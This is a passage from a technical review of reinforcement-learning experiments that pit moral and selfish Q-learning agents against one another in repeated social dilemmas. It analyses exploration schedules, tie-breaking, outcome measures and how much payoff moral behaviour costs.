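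The same paper suggests that aversion to being behind can lead to large losses. In a version of Harvest with seven agents, inequality-averse agents that saw true payoffs had a combined return of −1,935. They fired penalty beams at one another, each hit taking 50 points from the target, or almost stopped harvesting. A moral agent in such a group could lose a great deal without anyone exploiting it in the usual sense.

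*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022; manuscript posted online in July 2026) compares inequality aversion with a reward that combines fairness and altruism. Agents with the combined reward valued their partner's expected future rewards as well as their own, and valued the combination less when the two were unequal. In a difficult two-player version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts failed, both agents cleaned regularly in 9 of 10 runs with the combined reward, 2 of 10 with inequality aversion alone, and none with purely selfish rewards. The pair earned 0.31 points per step with the combined reward and 0.14 with inequality aversion.

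Their Harvest results show why equality alone is a poor target. Selfish agents scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality, but they exhausted the apples and earned 0.49 per step. Agents with the combined reward scored 0.96 for equality and earned 0.72. This comparison used a single random seed, so the exact figures deserve less weight than those from Cleanup. Still, it shows the levelling-down problem in a more complex environment, where agents can be almost perfectly equal while running out of food together.

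All these games offer every player the same payoffs for the same behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) examines games that don't. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds 5 years to any sentence. If both cooperate by staying silent, the prisoner with the conviction serves 6 years and the other serves 1. If the prisoner with the conviction defects alone, they serve 5 years and the other serves 3. Defecting shrinks the gap from 5 years to 2, so a reward based only on how equal the sentences are favours exploiting the other prisoner.

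The Fehr–Schmidt formula gives the better-off prisoner an equally odd incentive. If the other prisoner defects, the better-off prisoner serves 3 years to the other's 5 by cooperating, or 2 years to the other's 7 by defecting. With β above 1/3, the better-off prisoner prefers to cooperate. In the symmetric game, a Fehr–Schmidt player never cooperates with a defector.

Demir and colleagues found similar problems in learning agents. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 for each apple and five earned 1.5. Under the reward that Hughes and colleagues designed, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving. Under another equality-based reward, the pattern of beam hits suggests that low earners targeted high earners to reduce the gap. Demir and colleagues propose measuring each agent's running total against the lowest and highest totals it has reached so far, before comparing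 it with other agents' totals. In a two-player coin-collecting game with the same difference in rewards, agents with the revised inequality-averse reward learned to leave each other's coins alone.

In an experiment on how much material payoff moral agents lose by acting morally, an inequality-averse opponent's behavior is easiest to interpret when the game is symmetric. If a moral agent earns more than the opponent for the same action, the opponent may defect because of that difference, whatever the agent's moral standard.

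### Fixed and learning opponents

An experimenter also has to decide whether the opponent learns. Tennant and colleagues ran their six learning agents against each other and against four fixed opponents: Always Cooperate, Always Defect, tit-for-tat and one that moves at random.

A fixed opponent follows a rule that never changes, so a researcher can work out the best strategy against it by hand and check whether the agent found it. Every type of agent also faces the same opponent, so if the kindness agent earns less than the selfish agent against Always Defect, the difference comes from the agents.

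Only an opponent that learns can show whether a moral agent's behaviour teaches others to exploit it or to cooperate with it. But each agent then partly shapes the opponent it faces. A selfish learner trained with a kindness agent may play differently from one trained with another selfish agent. The material payoff each moral type loses therefore reflects both what the agent gives up and how its behaviour has changed the opponent. The result also depends on the learning settings and on chance, which is why Tennant and colleagues repeated each pairing 100 times.

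Always Defect is an unreliable substitute for a selfish learner. It works well enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the moral agent is the kindness agent, which both opponents end up exploiting in every run. But the deontological agent avoided exploitation in half of its runs against Always Defect and in none against the selfish learner. This agent gets the same reward for either action against a defector, so the difference must come from the details of the learning process.

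In the Stag Hunt the difference is reversed. Against Always Defect, the kindness agent gets 1 point a round. A selfish learner can discover that hunting the stag with a reliable partner gives it 5 points, more than the 4 from defecting, and it exploited other agents in at most 43 per cent of runs. Because the kindness agent always cooperates, it averaged at least 3.3 points against the selfish learner by the end. Testing it only against Always Defect would have greatly overstated the danger of a selfish opponent in this game.

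Inequality-averse opponents can follow a fixed rule too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an equality agent that assumes the other player will repeat its last move plays tit-for-tat. So does a Fehr–Schmidt player with the same assumption and β above 1/3, if it considers one round at a time. Tit-for-tat can therefore replace either one, unless the experimenter is studying how they learn. A learning equality agent can settle into mutual defection with a partner willing to cooperate, and a fixed rule that starts by cooperating would hide that risk.

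A compromise is to train an opponent, switch off its learning and test every agent against the same frozen copy. This keeps the comparison fair while using learned behaviour. But the copy's behaviour depends on the partner it trained with, so the experimenter needs to report which partner that was.

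## Running the two-player experiment

Tennant and colleagues paired six types of learning agent (selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality, kindness and mixed-virtue) in every combination, including two agents of the same type. This gives 21 pairings in each game and 63 across the three games. Each pairing is run 100 times for 10,000 rounds, so a replication has to simulate 63 million rounds. Each round takes little computation because it consists of two choices, a look-up in the payoff table and two small updates.

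### The settings

Both agents use Q-learning, with the previous round's pair of actions as the state, a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.90. An agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimated value in that state.

The exploration rate ε falls linearly from 1 in the first round to 0 in the last. A random choice between two actions picks the preferred one half the time, so an agent departs from its preference with probability ε/2. An agent makes about 5,000 random choices over a run, but only about 50 come in the last 1,000 rounds, and only about 25 of those go against its preference. An agent with a wrong estimate at round 9,000 therefore has few chances to discover the mistake.

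A replication also needs a state for the first round, starting values for the estimates, and a rule for choosing between actions with equal estimates. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, pick the first state at random and draw each starting estimate from the range between the lowest and highest payoffs. In *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023), all estimates start at 0 and the learner breaks ties at random. Some of the results below may depend on these choices, which a reader can check in Tennant's public repository of Python code for the experiments.

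### Measuring the outcome

Tennant and colleagues report how often each pair of actions occurred in the final round, as a percentage of the 100 runs. Exploration has ended by then, so these actions reflect what the agents have learned. With 100 runs, an outcome whose true frequency is 50 per cent will usually appear in 40 to 60 per cent of them. An outcome that never appears could still have a true frequency of about 3 per cent.

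They also add up three social outcome measures over all 10,000 rounds:

- Collective return: the sum of both players' payoffs
- Equality return: the sum of the equality reward
- Minimum return: the sum of the lower of the two payoffs in each round

The table shows what each measure would be if the same outcome occurred in every round.

| Game | Outcome in every round | Collective return | Equality return | Minimum return |
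|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Mutual cooperation | 60,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Exploitation | 50,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Mutual defection | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Mutual cooperation | 80,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Exploitation | 70,000 | 5,714 | 20,000 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Mutual defection | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
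| Stag Hunt | Mutual cooperation | 100,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Stag Hunt | Exploitation | 50,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Stag Hunt | Mutual defection | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploitation scores higher than mutual defection on the collective return and lower on the other two measures. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it also scores higher on the minimum return, because a lone volunteer still gets more than either player does when neither volunteers.

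The collective return is the sum of the utilitarian agent's moral rewards over the run, and the equality return is the same sum for the equality agent. A utilitarian agent that learns well should therefore score well on the collective return, so a high score is hardly independent evidence that its morality is good for society. The minimum return is a fairer test because none of the five moral agents learns from it.

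All three measures have the same value whether a selfish agent exploits a kindness agent or the other way round. To find out who loses, a researcher also has to record each player's own payoff.

Because the measures cover the whole run, they include thousands of rounds of random play. Suppose a pair of kindness agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefers cooperation from the start, and a pair of selfish agents prefers defection. On average, each agent follows its preference in 75 per cent of rounds. The kindness pair then has a collective return of about 55,000 and the selfish pair about 45,000. Without random play the figures would be 60,000 and 40,000, so random play halves the difference between the pairs.

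### Final actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent ended up defecting against every opponent. It exploited the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed-virtue agents in every run, and ended in mutual defection with the equality agent.

These unanimous results are easy to understand for the selfish, utilitarian, kindness and mixed-virtue agents. Each has one action that earns it more whatever the opponent does, so the better choice is clear from the first rounds. The deontological agent is the exception because it has no reason to cooperate with a defector.

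The equality agent behaved less consistently, exploiting the other moral agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, which was a mistake by its own standard. When Tennant and colleagues extended the runs from 10,000 to 50,000 rounds, it cooperated fully with the other moral agents, so it had not finished learning in the shorter runs.

A calculation suggests why the equality agent learns slowly. If its opponent cooperates with probability p, its expected reward is 1.2p − 0.6 higher for cooperating than for defecting. A kindness agent that is still exploring cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2. In the first round this probability is one half, so both actions give the equality agent the same expected reward. Halfway through the run, the kindness agent cooperates 75 per cent of the time and the difference is 0.3. The difference approaches 0.6 only near the end, when the equality agent has almost stopped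 exploring. A run of 50,000 rounds gives the equality agent five times as many exploratory moves at every stage.

From the shorter runs alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the equality agent takes advantage of cooperators about one time in six. There was no such risk against the selfish agent, because mutual defection already gives the equality agent its highest reward.

### Why the other two games are harder to learn

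In the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the selfish agent has the same difficulty as the equality agent. Its best action depends on how often the opponent cooperates, and against an opponent that moves at random, each action earns an average of 3 points.

Against a kindness agent, which cooperates except when it explores, a selfish agent does better by cooperating in the Stag Hunt and defecting in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In both games, the better action earns 1 − ε points a round more than the alternative. This advantage is only 0.2 points a round after 2,000 rounds and 0.8 after 8,000. Against Always Cooperate, which never explores, it is a full point from the first round.

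The selfish agent's final play reflects this difference. In both games, it played differently against Always Cooperate than against learning agents that had come to cooperate just as reliably. In the Stag Hunt, it exploited other agents in up to 43 per cent of runs, although cooperating with a reliable partner earns a higher payoff than betraying one. If the agent had learned the game completely, it would have played the same way against any two opponents that always cooperate.

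Some of the reported behaviour in these games probably comes from incomplete learning, including some of the selfish agent's cooperation in the Volunteer's Dilemma. This is an inference from comparing the two sets of results, and Tennant and colleagues did not test it by running the selfish agent for longer in those games. It matters because when a selfish agent cooperates by mistake, its moral partners look safer than they are.

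The update rule could produce such mistakes if the estimates start near zero. The estimates would then spend much of the run rising towards their long-run values, which can be as high as 50 in the Stag Hunt. The estimate for an agent's preferred action would rise more often because the agent takes that action more often.

Suppose a selfish agent's partner in the Stag Hunt now cooperates, and all of the agent's estimates are 20. Defecting once raises the estimate for defection by 0.01 × (4 + 0.9 × 20 − 20) = 0.02, while cooperating once raises the estimate for cooperation by 0.03. The estimate for defection therefore rises faster if the agent defects more than one and a half times as often as it cooperates. At an exploration rate of 50 per cent, an agent that prefers defection defects three times as often as it cooperates. If it formed that preference early, while its partner was still moving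 at random, the preference can keep growing stronger for a long time after the partner starts to cooperate.

It would eventually weaken. Permanent defection against a cooperator is worth 40 in this game, so the estimate for defection stops rising there, and the estimate for cooperation can catch up as the agent tries cooperating again. But even an estimate that the agent updates every round closes only a thousandth of the remaining gap to its long-run value each time, because the agent's estimate of the next state's value is also still too low. At that rate, halving the gap takes about 700 rounds, and the agent's 10,000 updates are spread over eight estimates.

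The same arithmetic works in the Volunteer's Dilemma with the actions exchanged, so an accidental early preference for cooperation can persist there.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish agent and an equality agent might not settle even with unlimited time. The selfish agent gets the most reward by doing the opposite of what its opponent does, and the equality agent by doing the same, so no pair of actions in a single round is best for both. If both volunteer, the selfish agent gains by shirking. The equality agent then gains by shirking too, which makes volunteering better for the selfish agent, and so on. The final round may fall at an arbitrary point in this cycle, so a replication should also record how often each outcome occurred over, say, the last 1,000 rounds.

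### Checking the agents against fixed opponents

The runs against the four fixed opponents make faulty learning easier to spot. The next table gives three agents' best responses, calculated from their rewards at the study's discount factor. It omits the utilitarian, kindness and mixed-virtue agents because their best response is to cooperate with all four opponents in all three games.

| Fixed opponent | Selfish: Prisoner's Dilemma | Selfish: Volunteer's Dilemma | Selfish: Stag Hunt | Equality: all games | Deontological: all games |
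|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Either |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Repeat its own last move | Cooperate after cooperation, otherwise either |
| Random | Defect | Either | Either | Either | Cooperate after cooperation, otherwise either |

Where the table lists "either", we can't infer the agent's values from the percentages in an experiment. For instance, a selfish agent that cooperates with the random opponent in half of its Stag Hunt runs hasn't shown any willingness to trust.

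Consistent with these calculations, the selfish agent volunteers against Always Defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and the kindness agent cooperates with Always Defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The selfish agent's play against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not match, because it ended up defecting in every run. Defecting now is a mistake even if the agent intends to defect in every later round. If it cooperates now, tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round, and the agent can collect 4 points by exploiting it before payoffs drop to 2. Its later rounds are then worth 22 points instead of 20. After discounting, that gain is worth 1.8 points, which is more than the 1 point the agent gives up by cooperating now.

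All 100 runs went the same way, which is hard to explain by bad luck but could result from an early preference for defection. Defecting earns 1 more point immediately, while the benefit of cooperating enters the agent's estimates only after the agent has learned that the next state is worth more. Defection would therefore have the higher estimate early in every run, and the agent would then update that estimate more often. This explanation again assumes low starting values. A repeat of the experiment could test it by starting every estimate at 40, the most any behaviour can earn in this game. Neglected actions would then look attractive until the agent tried them.

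*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes how rarely updated estimates can instead sustain cooperation. When two learners in the study start to defect, they rarely try cooperation, so each one's estimate for cooperation stays close to its value from when both were cooperating, while the estimate for defection falls. Both then return to cooperation at about the same time, and neither learns the payoff from cooperating with a defector. An outdated estimate can favour either action, depending on whether it is too low or too high.

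### The deontological agent and ties

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deontological agent defected in about half of its runs against Always Defect, but the selfish agent exploited it in every run. Tennant and colleagues attribute the deontological agent's behaviour towards defectors to indifference, since it receives a reward of 0 whether it cooperates or defects.

Indifference explains the even split against Always Defect, but not the difference between the two opponents. If the agent's estimates start at 0, its four estimates for states in which the opponent has just defected stay at exactly 0 throughout the run, even if the opponent sometimes cooperates, because the agent can always avoid later penalties. These four estimates are therefore tied against a selfish learner, just as they are against Always Defect.

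If the agent broke ties at random, it would cooperate in about half of the runs against each opponent. If it always picked the first action on the list, it would cooperate in all runs against both opponents or in none, depending on the order of the list. Neither rule leads to cooperation in half of the runs against one opponent and all of the runs against the other, so something else must have differed. One possibility is that the estimates did not start at 0, in which case early rounds with a learning opponent could have left a lasting preference for cooperation. Another is that the code handled fixed and learning opponents differently.

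Experiments in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show that a tie-breaking rule can affect which strategy a learner settles on. Two versions of the same learner differed only in whether they chose the lower-numbered or the higher-numbered action in a tie. When they reached an optimal strategy, they favoured different ones. A third version, which broke ties at random, settled on an inferior strategy more often than either, by nearly 30 percentage points.

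In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tie could greatly affect how vulnerable the deontological agent appears. With random tie-breaking and estimates that start at 0, the selfish agent would exploit it in about half of all runs instead of all of them, even though the deontological agent would follow the same norm and earn the same moral reward. So the 100 per cent figure is not good evidence that conditional cooperation leaves an agent defenceless. An experimenter could avoid the problem by adding a very small reward for one of the actions after the opponent defects, and stating which action it favours. A small reward for defecting would make the agent play much like tit-for-tat.

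### Exploration that never stops

When exploration stayed at 5 per cent, several types of agent, including the selfish one, settled on different strategies from run to run. An average over such runs can describe play that occurred in none of them. For example, if half the pairs always cooperate and the other half always defect, the average cooperation rate is 50 per cent.

Meylahn and Schäfer studied constant exploration with the same kind of learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent chooses between two actions in each of four states, so it has 16 possible strategies and a pair of agents has 256 combinations. The agents never settle permanently on one combination, because exploration can always reverse the order of two estimates. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measured the share of time that a pair spends on cooperative strategies, whereas earlier studies measured how often learners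 end up cooperating.

They found that selfish learners can spend most of their time cooperating, even though they never stop exploring. The learners use a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different moves. When both learners use it and one defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. They keep using the strategy when each learner's estimates are far enough apart that exploration rarely changes which is higher. A formula based on this idea predicted quite accurately which settings would produce cooperation in their simulations.

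With the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues chose for their Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents can't sustain cooperation by playing win-stay, lose-shift. If both agents play this strategy, one that defects gets 4 points and then 2 before cooperation resumes, compared with 3 and 3 for continuing to cooperate. At a discount factor of 0.9, defecting is worth 5.8 over the two rounds and cooperating is worth 5.7. Leaving exploration aside, defecting is better at any discount factor below 1. If mutual cooperation gave 3.2 points instead of 3, cooperating would be worth 6.08 at the same discount factor, and win-stay, lose-shift would become stable. The finding that selfish agents defect against each other may therefore depend on a small feature of the payoff table.

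Economists have met the same problem in research on pricing software, where cooperation means competing programs keeping prices high at customers' expense. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that apparent collusion between learning algorithms could come from imperfect exploration, without any sophisticated strategy. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, call such collusion "spurious" when it occurs in markets where genuine collusion is impossible. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), a learner playing against itself was more likely to learn to cooperate when its learning and exploration rates were lower, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

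The test for spurious collusion can be adapted to experiments with moral agents. An experimenter can set the selfish agents' discount factor to 0, so that only the current round counts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent then has no reason to cooperate with any opponent. If it still cooperates in the final round, the cause must be faulty learning.

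## Comparing the two scores: who pays, and to whom

In the two-player experiment, each agent ends a run with a total material payoff and a total moral reward. In an appendix to their 2023 study, Tennant and colleagues average these totals over the 100 runs and describe how they vary with the opponent.

The selfish agent exploits most of the moral agents, so it earns a higher payoff against them than against the equality agent or another selfish agent, where both players end up defecting. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed-virtue agents earn the most against one another and less against selfish and equality opponents, which exploit them.

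The utilitarian, deontological and mixed-virtue agents also get less moral reward against selfish and equality opponents. Tennant and colleagues conclude that, for these three, doing better morally goes together with doing better in the game. The equality and kindness agents get about the same moral reward against every opponent, so their two scores aren't linked in this way. The appendix describes the same pattern in all three games.

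The finding compares how one agent does against different opponents, so it isn't evidence that behaving morally increases an agent's payoff. A shopkeeper who never cheats will earn more in an honest town than in a town of thieves, but we can't infer from this whether she would earn more in either town by cheating.

### Three ways to compare

A researcher can compare the two scores in three ways:

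- **Across opponents:** keep the agent and change the opponent. This is the comparison in the appendix.
- **Across actions:** keep the opponent's action and change the agent's. The payoff difference is the cost per act.
- **Across types:** keep the opponent and put a selfish agent in the moral agent's seat. The payoff difference is the cost per type.

The scores can rise together across opponents and still pull apart across actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let a be 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let b be the same for the opponent. The utilitarian agent's scores for a round are:

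Material payoff = 2 + 2b − a

Moral reward = 4 + b + a

The utilitarian agent learns to cooperate with everyone, so in the final round its own cooperation (a) is always 1 and only the other player's cooperation (b) depends on the opponent. The opponent's cooperation raises both of the agent's scores. Against a defector, the agent gets a payoff of 1 and a moral reward of 5. Against a cooperator, it gets a payoff of 3 and a moral reward of 6. This explains the link between payoff and moral reward in the appendix.

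If the opponent's action stays the same, whether that is cooperating or defecting, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating gains 1 in moral reward and loses 1 in payoff. Comparing only opponents can't reveal this trade-off, because the agent's own behaviour never varies.

The phrase "playing better morally" is also misleading here, because the utilitarian agent does as well as it can by its own standard against both opponents. It gets a moral reward of 5 rather than 4 against a defector, and 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator. Its reward is lower against the selfish opponent because that opponent defects.

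Tennant and colleagues attribute the link to the best strategies for the game aligning with those that acting morally produces. This is true of some situations in their games. When a partner in the Stag Hunt cooperates, cooperating instead of defecting raises the agent's payoff from 4 to 5 and its utilitarian reward from 5 to 10. The strategies don't align in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting always gives the agent a higher payoff.

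### Cost per type in the final round

Comparing the types shows which agents lose material payoff by being moral. The appendix doesn't make this comparison, but the final-round percentages that Tennant and colleagues published are often enough to work it out. The losses below are calculated from those percentages and the payoff tables, and Tennant and colleagues did not report them.

The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed-virtue agents all end up cooperating with every learning opponent, so they earn the same payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each earns 1 against a selfish opponent, which is 1 less than the 2 a selfish agent earns in its place.

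Against the equality agent, the four cooperative moral agents earn 0.6 to 0.7 more than a selfish agent does, instead of less. The equality agent exploits them in 15 to 20 per cent of runs and cooperates with them in the rest, so they earn between 2.6 and 2.7 on average. A selfish agent ends in mutual defection with the same opponent and earns 2.

| Game | Opponent | The four cooperators earn | A selfish agent earns | Cost per type |
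|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Selfish | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Equality | 2.6 to 2.7 | 2 | −0.7 to −0.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | One of the four cooperators | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Selfish | 2.9 | 3.0 to 3.6 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Equality | 2.9 to 4.0 | 2.4 to 4.7 | Unclear |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | One of the four cooperators | 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
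| Stag Hunt | Selfish | At least 3.3 | 2.3 to 3.9 | Unclear |
| Stag Hunt | Equality | 4.3 to 4.5 | 3.2 to 3.6 | −1.3 to −0.7 |
| Stag Hunt | One of the four cooperators | 5 | 4.6 to 5.0 | −0.4 to 0 |

Most of the ranges exist because the published percentages don't account for every run. For example, two selfish agents in the Volunteer's Dilemma both cooperate in 21 per cent of runs and both defect in at most 25 per cent. In the remaining runs one exploits the other, and their payoffs average 3.5. The overall average is therefore between 3.0 and 3.6, depending on how often both defected. With only 100 runs, chance can also easily shift a percentage near 50 by several points, so a loss in payoff as small as 0.1 could really be zero.

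In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it is unclear how much the cooperators earn against an equality opponent. Tennant and colleagues write that selfish or equality agents exploit the cooperators 56 to 57 per cent of the time in this game, but they also describe exploitation among the non-selfish agents as low. The cooperators earn 2.9 against the equality agent if it exploits them at the higher rate, and close to 4 if it rarely exploits them.

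### What the opponent does with the agent's cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one formula explains all three costs:

Cost per type = 1 − 2 × (rise in the opponent's cooperation rate)

A moral agent gives up 1 point each time it cooperates and gains 2 points each time its opponent cooperates. Committing to cooperate therefore raises the agent's material payoff if it makes the opponent's cooperation rate more than 50 percentage points higher than it would be against a selfish agent.

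The selfish opponent defects against everyone, so an agent that cooperates with it loses 1 point and gains nothing in return. In the final round, the equality agent never cooperates with the selfish agent but cooperates with the four cooperators in 80 to 85 per cent of runs. That difference is worth 1.6 to 1.7 points to the cooperators, more than the 1 point they lose by cooperating. In the longer runs of 50,000 rounds, the equality agent cooperated with moral partners every time. If it still defected against the selfish agent, the net gain from being moral would grow to 1 point.

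In the third case, two of the cooperators meet. Each would also have cooperated with a selfish agent, so the rise is again zero and each gives up 1. A kindness agent therefore gives up as much when it cooperates with a utilitarian agent as when it cooperates with a selfish one.

The inequality-averse opponent in this calculation is the equality agent. Against a Fehr–Schmidt opponent, the moral agent could either lose or gain. If the opponent's dislike of being ahead is too weak to stop it exploiting a cooperator, the moral agent loses the full point, as it does against a selfish opponent. If that dislike is strong enough and the opponent learns that the moral agent is reliable, it may cooperate with the moral agent and defect against the selfish one, which would turn the loss into a gain of 1.

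The gain against an equality agent also depends on the selfish agent's limitations. A selfish player that understood how the equality agent learns could teach it to cooperate by cooperating for most of the run, then defect near the end. It would then earn more than the moral agent. The selfish Q-learner doesn't plan this way, so it teaches the equality agent to defect and then has to play against a defector.

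The pattern is different when the moral agent is the equality agent, which loses nothing against an opponent that would exploit it but gives up payoff by not exploiting cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earns 2 against a selfish opponent, the same as a selfish agent does. Against the four cooperators it earns 3.15 to 3.2, about 0.8 less than the 4 a selfish agent earns. The difference would be a full point if the equality agent had finished learning, but in some runs it still exploits a cooperator, which raises its payoff.

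When two equality agents play each other, both defect in half of the runs. In the other half, they must either both cooperate or one must exploit the other, so the average payoff is between 2.5 and 3. Overall, each agent earns between 2.25 and 2.5, slightly more than the 2 that a selfish agent earns against an equality agent.

How much the mixed-virtue agent loses depends on the weights the designer chooses. Tennant and colleagues tried other weights against a selfish opponent and found that the agent avoided exploitation only when equality had a weight above 0.8, where it behaved much like a pure equality agent. Under the reward formula, though, defecting against a permanent defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes the better choice once the weight on equality passes 0.625. Incomplete learning could explain the gap between the two thresholds. Early in the run, while the opponent still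 cooperates about half the time, cooperation earns the mixed-virtue agent more at any equality weight below 1, and the agent may not have time to unlearn cooperating.

### The same calculation with fixed opponents

Tennant and colleagues also describe the agents' final actions against opponents that don't learn. Based on these, the next table shows how much payoff the utilitarian, kindness and mixed-virtue agents lose against each type of opponent, assuming the agents always cooperate.

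| Fixed opponent | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Random | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the twelve losses in this table exceeds 1, and four are zero. In the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, both actions earn 3 points on average against the random opponent, so acting morally doesn't lower the agent's average payoff.

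Moral agents earned more than a selfish agent in the same position only against tit-for-tat, and in every case because the selfish agent had learned poorly. In the Stag Hunt, the selfish agent ended in mutual cooperation in half of its runs and mutual defection in the other half, averaging 3.5 points, while the moral agents earned 5. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it exploited tit-for-tat in half of its runs and was exploited in the other half, again averaging 3.5, while the moral agents earned 4. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent that had learned fully would have earned as much as the moral agents.

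Two agents that aren't in the table also lose payoff against Always Defect. The deontological agent loses 0.5 instead of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, because it defects in half of the runs. It defects that often because of the tie in its moral reward, not because of any rule about self-defence. The equality agent matches Always Defect by defecting in every run. It loses nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma it earns 1, whereas a selfish agent would volunteer and earn 2. Of the two agents, only the equality agent loses payoff in that game.

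### Why totals understate the cost

The losses in material payoff given above are for the final round, when exploration has ended. The appendix uses totals over all 10,000 rounds, which understate how much moral behaviour reduces an agent's payoff.

If both agents again prefer their final actions from the start, each takes its preferred action in 75 per cent of rounds on average and the other in 25 per cent. A utilitarian agent facing a selfish opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma then averages 2 + 2 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 1.75 points a round. A selfish agent in its place averages 2 + 2 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.25. The gap is 0.5, half the final-round gap.

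The gain against an equality opponent shrinks in the same way, from 0.6–0.7 points to 0.3–0.35. Random actions make every type of agent behave more alike, so they reduce the measured losses and gains equally.

This assumption is a simplification, but it fits the results of Tennant and colleagues, who report that rewards moved towards their final values in a nearly straight line and attribute this to the steady fall in exploration. Under the assumption, the utilitarian agent's expected payoff against a selfish opponent would fall linearly from 2.5 points in the first round to 1 in the last.

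An experimenter who wants to measure how much payoff an agent's learned behaviour gives up could total only the last 1,000 rounds. Random actions average 5 per cent of the moves in those rounds, so 95 per cent of the gap would remain. The experimenter could also switch off learning and exploration after the run and have the two agents play some extra rounds.

The same assumption gives expected totals for both scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The "cooperator" is a learning opponent that prefers to cooperate, such as the kindness agent. The equality agent defects against the selfish opponent and cooperates with the cooperator, which is how it behaved once it had enough time to learn.

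| Agent | Payoff against selfish | Payoff against cooperator | Moral reward against selfish | Moral reward against cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 17,500 | 27,500 | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| Deontological | 17,500 | 27,500 | −4,200 | −8,300 |
| Equality | 22,500 | 27,500 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Kindness | 17,500 | 27,500 | 37,500 | 37,500 |
| Mixed-virtue | 17,500 | 27,500 | 6,750 | 7,750 |

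These figures agree with the appendix for all five agents except the deontological one. The utilitarian and mixed-virtue agents get more moral reward and more payoff against the cooperator, while the equality and kindness agents get more payoff but no more moral reward.

### The two agents without a link

The kindness agent shows no link between moral reward and payoff because its moral reward ignores the opponent. It gets 5 points for each cooperative act, and it cooperates about 7,500 times in a run whoever it plays. Swapping a cooperative opponent for a selfish one lowers its payoff by 10,000 points but leaves its moral reward unchanged, so you can't tell from the moral reward alone that the opponent is exploiting it.

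Even without a link, this agent gives up the full 1 point in every round in which it cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the utilitarian agent does. The two agents have identical payoffs in the table and differ only in whether their moral rewards depend on the opponent's cooperation.

The equality agent's moral reward depends on the opponent's action, but the agent can offset a change in that action by changing its own. When the opponent defects, the agent defects too, and the payoffs are equal again. Its total payoff for the run still falls from 27,500 to 22,500, because mutual defection gives each player less than mutual cooperation. Its moral reward doesn't reflect this loss, because it is 1 for both outcomes.

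In the shorter runs of the actual experiment, the equality agent hadn't fully learned to cooperate with cooperators. It exploited them in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, which lowers its expected moral reward against them from 8,000 to between 7,600 and 7,700, slightly below its reward against the selfish opponent. The difference is small enough to fit the appendix's description of the rewards as stable.

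The absence of a link therefore means different things for these two agents. Against a selfish opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the kindness agent loses one point per round compared with a selfish agent, while the equality agent loses nothing.

### A conflict over the deontological agent

Tennant and colleagues write that the deontological agent gets a smaller moral reward against selfish and equality opponents than against other moral agents, but the agent's reward formula implies a larger one.

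The agent receives a penalty of 5 when it defects after the opponent has cooperated. It learns to cooperate, so late in a run it defects only through random actions, with probability ε/2 at an exploration rate of ε. A selfish opponent cooperates by accident with the same probability, so the chance of a penalty is ε/2 × ε/2. A cooperative opponent cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2, so the chance is ε/2 × (1 − ε/2).

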